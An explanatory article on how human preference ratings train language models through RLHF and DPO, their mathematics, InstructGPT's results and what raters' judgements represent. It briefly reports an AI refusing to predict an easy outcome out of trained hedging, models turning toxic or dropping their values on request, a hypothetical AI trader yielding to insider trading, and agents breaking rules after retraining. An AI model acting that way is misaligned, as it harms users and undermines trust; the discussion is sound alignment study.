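# Human Preference Ratings as a Correction Signal for AI: Bias, Narrowness and Limits

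## How language models are trained on text and then on ratings

Human preference ratings are people's judgements of an AI system's output, most often made by reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Developers of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these judgements in bulk and use them to change how a model behaves. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarizing text and, by 2022, to following general written instructions.

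A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, which gives it its fluency and most of its knowledge. Training on human ratings then changes how often it produces the different kinds of text it could write. Whatever raters favour becomes more common, including things they favour for poor reasons.

### Predicting the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. In the first stage, pre-training, the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture, gives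 the usual amount as 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, selected from a pool 10 to 20 times larger.

This training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained on people's judgements. To write with it, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The lecture calls this "glorified autocomplete". For example, given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. It continued the text as some document might have, whereas an assistant would have given only the name.

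Since 2022, some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have called a base model a simulator, to distinguish the model from the characters whose words it produces. For example, a model might be given the unfinished sentence "Asked whether the city should close the old bridge to cars, the speaker leaned into the microphone and replied". The speaker could plausibly turn out to be a shopkeeper who says the plan would ruin her street, or a cyclist who complains that it comes ten years late. The model gives some probability to both, so two continuations sampled from the same prompt can take opposite sides. If "a butcher from the high street" replaces "the speaker", a speech against the closure becomes much more likely. The opinion about the bridge belongs to the character, not the model, and the next prompt brings in a different character.

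Pre-training doesn't mark any of these voices as the one to use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to learn that the misconception exists, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Post-training, which is everything developers do after pre-training to turn the base model into an assistant, selects among the outputs the model can produce.

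### Collecting comparisons

Most later work adapts a training method from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The models are long obsolete, but the paper gives unusually detailed figures.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, who wrote example answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is still imitation, but the text is better chosen. To produce the ratings, contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what those customers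 had wanted. Two contractors comparing the same pair of responses agreed about 73% of the time.

Other teams have asked for judgements in other forms. In early RLHF work on language, from 2019, researchers asked people to pick the best of four completions, and later projects switched to pairs (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). Some interfaces offer an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF. Developers also collect ratings in consumer products, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing a user two answers side by side.

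Lambert also notes that winning a comparison only means a response was preferred to the one shown with it. Both responses may be wrong, and the comparison still goes into the preference data, the collection of prompts, responses and recorded choices. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers buy them in rounds as the model changes. Lambert outlines a contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and describes a contract worth roughly $500,000 as small.

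### Turning comparisons into scores

Raters can judge only a tiny fraction of the responses a model might give. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which takes any prompt and response and returns a number. To connect numbers with choices, most of them use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

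Suppose the reward model gives two responses to the same prompt, A and B, the scores r(A) and r(B). The probability that a rater picks A is modelled as P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training uses the recorded comparisons to adjust the reward model so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, with larger adjustments where the current scores have the order badly wrong.

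Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B. The odds are three to one, and the gap in scores that fits them is the natural logarithm of 3:

r(A) − r(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt is informative. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until the answers the contractors had written averaged zero.

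The formula also determines the reward model's predictions for pairs that nobody compared. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to some third response C, the two reward gaps add up to 2 ln 3, and the predicted share preferring A to C is 90%. Real raters may not follow this pattern, but the fit was decent in practice. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. That is nearly as accurate as using one contractor's choice to predict another's.

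### Training the model against the scores

The rest of the procedure can run without people. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels.

Left to itself this process would run off course. The reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. Developers therefore charge the language model for moving away from where it started. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, with the prompt left out for brevity, training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

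E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here y is a response, and π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. E_π[r(y)] is the average score of the responses that π produces. The starting model is π_base. KL(π ‖ π_base), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π_base. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) over responses drawn from π, and it equals zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The number β is the optimization pressure. A large β reduces the penalty for drift, so the scores have more influence on training. In practice, the starting model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning, as it had for InstructGPT, and is not the raw base model.

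This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to one. The formula can be derived by comparing two responses, A and B. Moving a small amount of probability from B to A raises the average score in proportion to the gap, r(A) − r(B). It also adds to the penalty for moving the odds away from their starting value, and it adds more the further the odds have already moved. The gain and the added penalty balance when training has multiplied the starting odds of A against B by exp(β · (r(A) − r(B))).

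With a gap of ln 3, that multiplier is 3 to the power β. If the base model gives each response half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 3 to 1 at β = 1, 9 to 1 at β = 2, and 81 to 1 at β = 4. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a base model that rarely produces A.

| Optimization pressure | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
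| β = 1 | 75% | 25% |
| β = 2 | 90% | 50% |
| β = 4 | about 98.8% | 90% |

If the base model is evenly split between A and B, training with β = 1 reproduces the raters' division of opinion, and higher values of β exaggerate it. A quarter of the raters preferred B, but at β = 4 the model gives B about once in 82 tries. The starting point also matters, and the last column shows that a response three quarters of raters prefer can still be the rarer one at β = 1. If the base model gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the response's score.

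Some works use β for the inverse of what it means in the table. Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β holds the model closer to its start. Lambert (2025) does the same in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that contains the chapter on preference data. A β of 0.25 in those works corresponds to a β of 4 in the table.

The percentages assume an exact solution. Training algorithms such as proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, only approximate it, and Shapira and colleagues expect a good match only when training runs nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model. The formula predicts the direction in which ratings push a model more reliably than it predicts exact rates.

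The method worked very well at producing answers that raters liked. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then hired a second set of contractors, who had supplied no training data but favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This rules out the possibility that the model had only learned the quirks of the 40 original contractors. But the second set came from the same vendors as the first, so the result doesn't show how far a wider public would agree.

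### Two other ways to use the same ratings

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids both steps. They rearranged the formula for π(y) to solve for the score. If training ends at the solution that formula gives, a response's score must equal (1/β) · ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels and the differences can be calculated from the two language models alone. A developer can then train directly on the recorded comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get more weight, and in experiments without this weighting, the model could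 degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning in summarization and short dialogue.

DPO has the same objective as RLHF and learns from the same choices, so bias in the ratings can enter the model under either method. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), an analysis of what raters' judgements are for, extends almost all of its argument to DPO for similar reasons.

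Best-of-N selection does not change the language model's parameters. The program draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. N sets the optimization pressure, as β does in the exponential formula, but selection depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. The base model in the earlier example gives A and B half the time each. With N = 4, the user sees B only if all four draws are B, so A appears about 94% of the time. That figure is the same whether 75% of raters preferred A or only 51% did, provided the reward model scores A above B. Under the exponential formula with β = 4, a 51% majority would raise A to only 54%.

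### How far developers in 2026 still rely on raters

There is little public information about how much AI developers rely on human ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning pre-trained models with human goals. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of how people's preferences differ, says most providers depend heavily on it and criticizes them for disclosing little about the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants, says post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, often using synthetic data that developers generate from written principles, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". All three papers make these statements as background to other work, and none reports how many ratings developers use.

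Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. As of 2026, he writes, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular models, while teams new to RLHF often skip human raters and rely on AI feedback or a reward model trained by someone else. Lambert nonetheless concludes in his textbook that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data. Human raters may also still influence the models of teams that skip them, because a reward model trained elsewhere can reproduce the preferences of whoever rated the responses it learned from.

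## What ratings add that imitation lacks

The case for correcting a language model with ratings rests on three premises:

1. Prediction training scores a model on how likely a text is, not on whether it is acceptable.
2. People's writing contains bad conduct as well as good, and a simulator continues either kind, depending on the prompt.
3. Raters judge what the model itself wrote, by whether they approve of it.

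If these three premises hold, ratings add a standard that prediction lacks, though not necessarily a good one. All three are roughly true, but a base model learns more about approval from text than they suggest, which affects what ratings can add.

### What text already teaches about norms

A training document might describe a shop assistant insulting a customer. Training makes the insult more probable in that context, as it would any other sentence. But the document may then describe the customer's complaint and the manager's apology, and the model has to learn what customers object to in order to predict these. Reviews, court judgments, advice columns and moderators' warnings provide many more examples. A base model could therefore contain much information about norms before anyone rates its output.

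In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define sanctions as words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. They argue that people can learn norms from sanctions aimed at somebody else, for example through gossip. They also revisit a 2016 safety problem about getting a cleaning robot to throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. Researchers then expected such common sense to be hard to write into a reward function. Language models already have it, and a developer can tell one to behave as a human janitor would.

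The information a model has doesn't determine how it behaves. To write a convincing fraudulent email, for example, a model needs some representation of what victims find suspicious. Leibo and colleagues note that a line in the prompt can make a model act like a righteous person or a psychopath, and that a further instruction can change the character again.

A good prompt closed only part of the gap between GPT-3, a base model, and OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples that helped it follow instructions, contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71%.

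The case for ratings is harder to make when developers choose the text a model imitates, because if contractors write good answers, the likely answers are mostly acceptable ones. Yet InstructGPT, which was also trained on ratings, won about 73% of comparisons with a model that had only imitated the contractors' answers. One plausible reason is that example answers show a model what to write but don't mark its own mistakes. Raters compare responses the model tends to give, and training on their comparisons makes the worse responses less likely.

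Raters judge the model's own output only in a loose sense, however. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were of responses from supervised fine-tuned models, and only some were of responses from models already in reinforcement learning. Raters therefore mostly judged an earlier version of the model, and the reward model's estimate of their judgement was then used to correct the later one.

### Ratings as evidence of approval

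The exact solution to the RLHF objective has a second interpretation, which helps to show what ratings can change. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that RLHF with a penalty for drift amounts to conditioning, which means updating probabilities on a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(y | approved) ∝ P(y) · P(approved | y)

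Let P(y) be the base model's probability for a response, π_base(y), and suppose the chance of approval is proportional to exp(β · r(y)). The right-hand side then becomes π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)), the formula given earlier for the fully trained model. It describes the responses that would remain if someone sampled from the base model and kept only the approved ones.

For example, suppose a base model gives responses A and B equally often, and raters approve of A 60% of the time and B 20% of the time. If we keep only the approved responses from 200 samples, we expect 60 copies of A and 20 of B, so A's share rises to 75%. This is the same share that β = 1 gives. Setting β = 4 is like keeping only responses that win approval four times in a row, which raises the odds of A over B to 81 to 1. Approval from four independent raters might justify such confidence, but a high β counts the same evidence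 several times without adding new raters.

The equivalence doesn't depend on there being only two responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, includes a short proof. Write π* for the conditioned model and Z for the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the score gives

r(y) = (1/β) · [ln π*(y) − ln π_base(y) + ln Z]

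When this replaces r(y) in the RLHF objective, the terms in π_base cancel, leaving

(1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change Z, so it can raise this quantity only by bringing the model π closer to π*. The divergence reaches zero when the two are identical.

Without the penalty for drift, the best solution would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and say it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty keeps the probability spread over many possible texts. They also note that reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates in practice, while a method that moves a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning does about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF works because it stays near a target distribution, not because it maximizes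 reward.

On this view, ratings mostly select a character. Two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the base model, and a response the base model could never write stays impossible. Describing the speaker as a butcher in a prompt changes the odds in a similar way, but only for that prompt, whereas training changes the model's parameters. Lambert says that what RLHF adds to a model is a hard question, and he finds style the most compelling way to think about it.

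InstructGPT's behaviour in French fits this account. Almost all of its fine-tuning data was in English. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. So few French examples are unlikely to have taught it French or storytelling. More likely, training made it carry out requests by default. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the behaviour, but they did not choose among the outputs.

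Selection still adds information. Pre-training text contains the norms of courtrooms, locker rooms and technical support desks, but nothing in pre-training determines which of them an assistant should follow. Ratings can teach a model which norms apply to its job, even if it had already learned those norms. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain how this training affects prompts that nobody rated. That depends on how the reward model and the language model generalize.

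Actual training also departs from the formula. Korbak and colleagues cite an experiment in which average reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model, a pattern their account doesn't yet explain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty on divergence often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a set level. The penalty can produce a higher reward-model score for the same divergence without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

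### What training on ratings corrected

InstructGPT's 2022 results remain a useful test because Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness as well as human preference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training also included demonstrations, so these corrections can't be attributed to ratings alone.

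The results on toxic language were much weaker. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic output, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but contractors liked its responses least in this test, perhaps because many were very short or broken. Training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive, which looks more like selecting an obliging character than teaching decency.

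InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on a test of social bias that used pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes. The team counted a model as unbiased if it gave both sentences in a pair the same probability. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made its probabilities more uneven. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the instructed models had become more certain in general, whether or not they favoured the stereotyped sentence. The measure may therefore have picked up confidence as well as prejudice.

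Training on ratings also made the model worse at some tasks raters hadn't been asked about, including reading comprehension tests and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the training reduced these declines more than strengthening the penalty for drift did.

Ratings may also make a model's use of language more like people's. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. They tested the models on subject–verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences were acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version's answers were the most like people's, mistakes included, and it was more uncertain where people's answers varied more. The humanlike mistakes are surprising if ratings reward only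 good answers. One possible explanation is that the base model had already learned these human patterns and training made it better at expressing them when asked a question.

The result may not extend far beyond GPT-3 and those three tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a much wider range of experiments, including word association, memory, risky choice and economic games. It covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, but it makes it hard to claim that human feedback generally makes models more human-like.

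### How a rating differs from correction among people

A comparison records only which response someone preferred, so ratings are not just a larger-scale version of how people correct each other. They lack what *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) calls norm participation, which means treating norms as reasons for acting, which people can offer, request and challenge. The paper distinguishes this from norm conformance, which means acting in line with a norm, as a captioning model does when its labels match those in its training data.

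If someone says "There is a tiger", a listener can object that the animal is a leopard, because tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. The speaker can accept the point, look again, or argue that the listener is wrong. Such repairs are common. One study that Schlangen cites found an attempted repair about every 1.4 minutes of conversation. Some disputes are about the norm for using a word. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists call them fruit.

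Schlangen argues that even a model that conformed accurately could still need correcting, because there is no single correct set of norms to find in the data. No amount of labelling will settle what counts as a weed, for example, because people have different reasons for wanting plants gone.

InstructGPT is an example of what can go wrong when ratings come without reasons. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about what an answer could establish, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this contributed to the model's hedging on easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. A new employee given the same instruction could have asked whether it applied to easy questions.

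Current assistants do give reasons and accept corrections in conversation, much more than the models available when Schlangen was writing. But those conversations happen after the ratings have been used in training. Unless developers also collect written feedback, the model receives no explanation when a comparison changes its parameters, and it can't dispute the rating.

In the theory of sanctions that Leibo and colleagues propose, a norm exists when people across a society consistently approve or disapprove of some behaviour because others do. A sanction informs everyone who hears about it, even if it doesn't reach the person who misbehaved. No individual can change a norm alone. With ratings, by contrast, a few dozen contractors can change how a model behaves towards all its users, who never see what the contractors approved of. A company can also tell raters to apply its rubric, much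 as a court instructs a jury, in which case their choices may not express their own approval.

People also sanction misconduct differently from incompetence. Leibo and colleagues describe a study of the Turkana, a pastoral people in Kenya, in which participants heard stories about warriors who had failed to contribute to a raid. Participants were more willing to endorse punishments, such as criticism or refusing to lend an animal, when the warrior was a coward than when he was unskilled. A comparison between two responses does not record this difference. A clumsy answer and an improper one can lose by the same margin, and the reward model then gives both a lower score.

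As a partial remedy, Leibo and colleagues suggest letting communities run their own versions of a model and correct them during use. Software could detect approval and disapproval in what users write, instead of having them press a button. The people making corrections would then be closer to those affected by them. However, members might leave the work to others, since everyone benefits from a well-behaved model whether or not they helped train it.

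### Learning conduct through selection

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when people repeatedly keep the AI agents whose actions they reward and discard the others. The model contains many copies of an agent, and each must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In each round the environment rewards the same choice for every copy. Copies that made that choice reproduce, and the rest disappear.

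Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of surviving any given round. But if every copy does so, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

0.8 · ln f + 0.2 · ln(1 − f)

The population grows fastest when it divides its choices in the same proportions as the rewards (f = 0.8), even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). When an agent learns these proportions from human rewards, Brennan and colleagues call it socialization.

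Their proofs also show how later training can undo what an agent has learned. Suppose an agent starts without a strong leaning and sees people reward conduct 100 times in some situation. If it then enters a test environment that rewards only task completion, reversing its preference takes 100 exposures to that situation, but it will more likely than not break the rule at least once in the first 12.

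The team then trained small neural networks under simulated human rewards. A network that predicted which action the environment would reward, and kept training on its whole history, nearly matched the proportions. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing whichever action was rewarded more often, much as high optimization pressure exaggerates the majority preference among raters. In situations where the simulated humans had never rewarded the task, the prediction network with full history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 exposures to the task-only environment. Prediction networks that learned only from the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures.

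All of this used an equation to supply the "human" rewards, with no human rater or language model. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on an open-weight language model, with people judging conflicts between tasks and rules, but they have not run it. They also acknowledge that an agent will learn whatever its environment rewards, appropriate or not. In their version of socialization, the agent cannot ask why or dispute a verdict, and in that respect it is closer to training on ratings than to raising children.

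### Whether the text held wider values

Some researchers think the correction argument is backwards. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 post from an AI safety project, argues that a simulator models the wide range of human values in its training text, whereas a feedback signal captures far fewer. Optimizing strongly for a few values tends to sacrifice the others. The post also suggests that a system may be safer if it forms a broad picture of human values before it acquires goals than if it starts with fixed goals. RLHF follows this order because it comes after pre-training, but the post warns that it could erode the values the model has already learned.

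Under the formula for the trained model, training with a penalty for drift can make a minority view very rare, as it did at β = 4 in the earlier table, but does not remove it. Without the penalty, the view would vanish. The danger therefore depends on how strongly developers optimise for the ratings and on what the raters favoured. Measured losses of variety in trained models give this worry some support. The post includes no experiment of its own, and it acknowledges that the training text is itself a biased sample that may lack some values.

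A commenter on the post objected that humans are not aligned either. They have their own goals and can understand human values well without fully living by them, so a simulation of a human has the same problem. The post's author agreed, and explained that the claim concerned only the dangers of unlimited optimization towards alien goals. A simulator can represent a wide range of values, including a swindler's as well as a victim's, and that range alone doesn't determine whose values the model will act on.

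Training on ratings also doesn't necessarily erase the other characters a model can play. When asked to be toxic, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3, and Leibo and colleagues report that asking a modern model to drop its values often works. In these cases, training changed the model's default behavior more than it reduced what the model could produce.

The post gives the example of an AI stock trader with an opportunity for insider trading. It predicts that a well-chosen simulated character would refuse in most cases, as a decent person would, but would give in if the company's instructions pushed hard enough. A base model has no trained default to resist such pressure. Ratings could strengthen the refusal, provided raters saw similar cases and preferred the trader who turned down the profit.

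## What a rating stands for

A rater who prefers the AI trader that refuses to profit from inside information could mean any of several things, and the preference data would look the same in each case. She might like the way the refusal reads. She might judge it the better answer because the trade is illegal. She might have no view of her own but guess from the instructions that the developer wants refusals. Or she might think the public shouldn't let AI systems trade on inside information, and treat her choice as a vote.

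What a rating stands for matters when a developer disagrees with it. If the rating expresses the rater's taste, it can be unusual but not mistaken. If it is a judgement of quality, it can be mistaken, and an expert such as a securities lawyer might correct it. If it is a guess about what the developer wants, the developer can settle the question by stating its wishes. If it is a vote, throwing it out because the developer thinks the voter was wrong defeats the purpose of holding a vote.

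### Three roles for raters

Developers seldom say which kind of answer they want from raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne describes three roles raters can have and argues that each calls for a different way of collecting ratings.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to read every response. They try to answer as the designers would, and designers who disagree with a rating can overrule it. In the evidence role, raters know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the authority role, the raters' decision counts because of who they are, as a legislature's does. It gives the designers a reason to change the system even if it doesn't persuade them.

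Taste has no separate role in this scheme, but it becomes evidence when a developer wants to know what users like.

| Role | Who should rate | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Treat it as error and use one label |
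| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with each other | Usually take the majority answer |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't use the designers' labels or agreement among raters | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't use the designers' labels or agreement among raters | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

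Agreement among raters is a poor check in the last two rows because a representative sample of a divided public ought to disagree.

Published methods often mix the roles. Ouyang and colleagues treated ratings as an extension of their own judgment when they wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring. But Coyne notes that Ouyang's team also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which makes more sense if raters know things the researchers don't. In a 2022 Anthropic project, researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement, which is closer to treating ratings as evidence. Yet the researchers also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases,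 where their own views could influence the ratings.

Extension and authority can't be combined, because a developer that screens out raters who disagree with it destroys the independence that would give the remaining raters authority. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers want raters to track the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries are often right and because a fair procedure selected the jurors.

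### One disputed answer in each role

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly before a wedding, and the assistant suggests a diet of 900 calories a day. Seven of ten raters call the answer harmless, but the designers think it is harmful.

If the raters' job is extension, the seven have made a mistake. The designers can relabel the answer as harmful, clarify the instructions and drop raters who keep missing such cases.

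If the ratings are evidence about whether the diet would injure people, they should make the designers less sure that it would, by an amount that depends on how reliable the raters are. Suppose each rater independently gets such questions right 60% of the time. Three of the "harmless" verdicts cancel out the three "harmful" ones, and the remaining four favour "harmless" by (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Designers who began 80% sure that the answer was harmful should now put the probability that it is harmless at 56%. But if the seven raters who said "harmless" all believed the same myth about crash diets, their verdicts count for little more than one. And if raters do no better than chance on nutrition, the designers should ignore the split and ask dietitians.

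If the ratings are evidence about community views, they suggest that roughly 70% of people consider the answer harmless. The designers' own opinion does not affect that estimate. The designers can accept the estimate and still withhold the answer, because a popular diet may be dangerous.

If the raters have authority, their verdict gives the designers a reason to allow the answer, even if the designers are still convinced that it is harmful. But the verdict must reflect a reasonable view of what "harmful" means. If raters called the diet harmless because they liked the answer's layout, their verdict would not give the designers a reason to allow the answer.

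### Whether raters can have authority

Coyne doesn't think a single rater has any authority over a developer. A group of raters might, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has consented to its authority, which developers seldom do explicitly. InstructGPT's contractors would not count as such a sample, because OpenAI had screened them for agreement.

One objection Coyne considers is that "authority" is too grand a word for people comparing answers on a screen. He replies that he means only the ability to give others a somewhat binding reason to act, whether or not they agree. Another is that raters assess outputs for qualities such as harmfulness, so they can only give designers reasons to believe something. Coyne answers that many of these questions are so open or difficult that answering them is closer to making a decision than to reporting a fact.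 If a developer just asks which output a rater prefers, the answer need not be evidence of anything.

The last objection is that the designers set up the process and the raters are accountable to them. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself. A developer could likewise write the questions and choose a method for combining the answers without interfering further.

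That reply shows authority is possible, but not that it is common. An AI company can usually discard a batch of ratings, reword the question and buy another batch without telling anyone. Unless it commits in advance to accepting the result, its raters are only advisers. Coyne also warns that a company could present its system as reflecting independent judgement while keeping control, and so appear to pass on responsibility for any harm.

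Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question and collecting the ratings for each kind separately. Extension suits the assistant's tone, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. Community views should settle what counts as offensive, and raters with relevant knowledge should judge accuracy. For political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, he favours authority, even though who won is a matter of fact. When an accurate answer is also offensive, he suggests asking which of the three roles should settle the conflict, but this leaves open who makes that choice.

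### Answers without settled opinions

All of these roles assume that the rater has a view to report, an assumption survey researchers have long questioned. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this finding and later behavioural research to the ratings used in AI training.

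An answer can fail to express a settled preference in two ways. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is a view that someone forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although these mean the same thing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that stress at work may also shift ratings, but they have not yet tested this.

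A constructed preference can still be informative. If someone chooses A over B on 75% of occasions, she has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn it. If her choice depends on wording or on which response she sees first, the model should not learn that dependence. A non-attitude contains no information about the rater's values.

Raters with firm opinions can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Suppose a user says he has just lost his job. One rater finds a list of available benefits more helpful, and another prefers a few sentences of sympathy. They might agree about which response is more informative and which is kinder, but mean different things by "helpful". Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each would give the same answer, so the developer needs to ask a clearer one.

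### How consistent raters are

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The team used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were. In a larger pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as similar.

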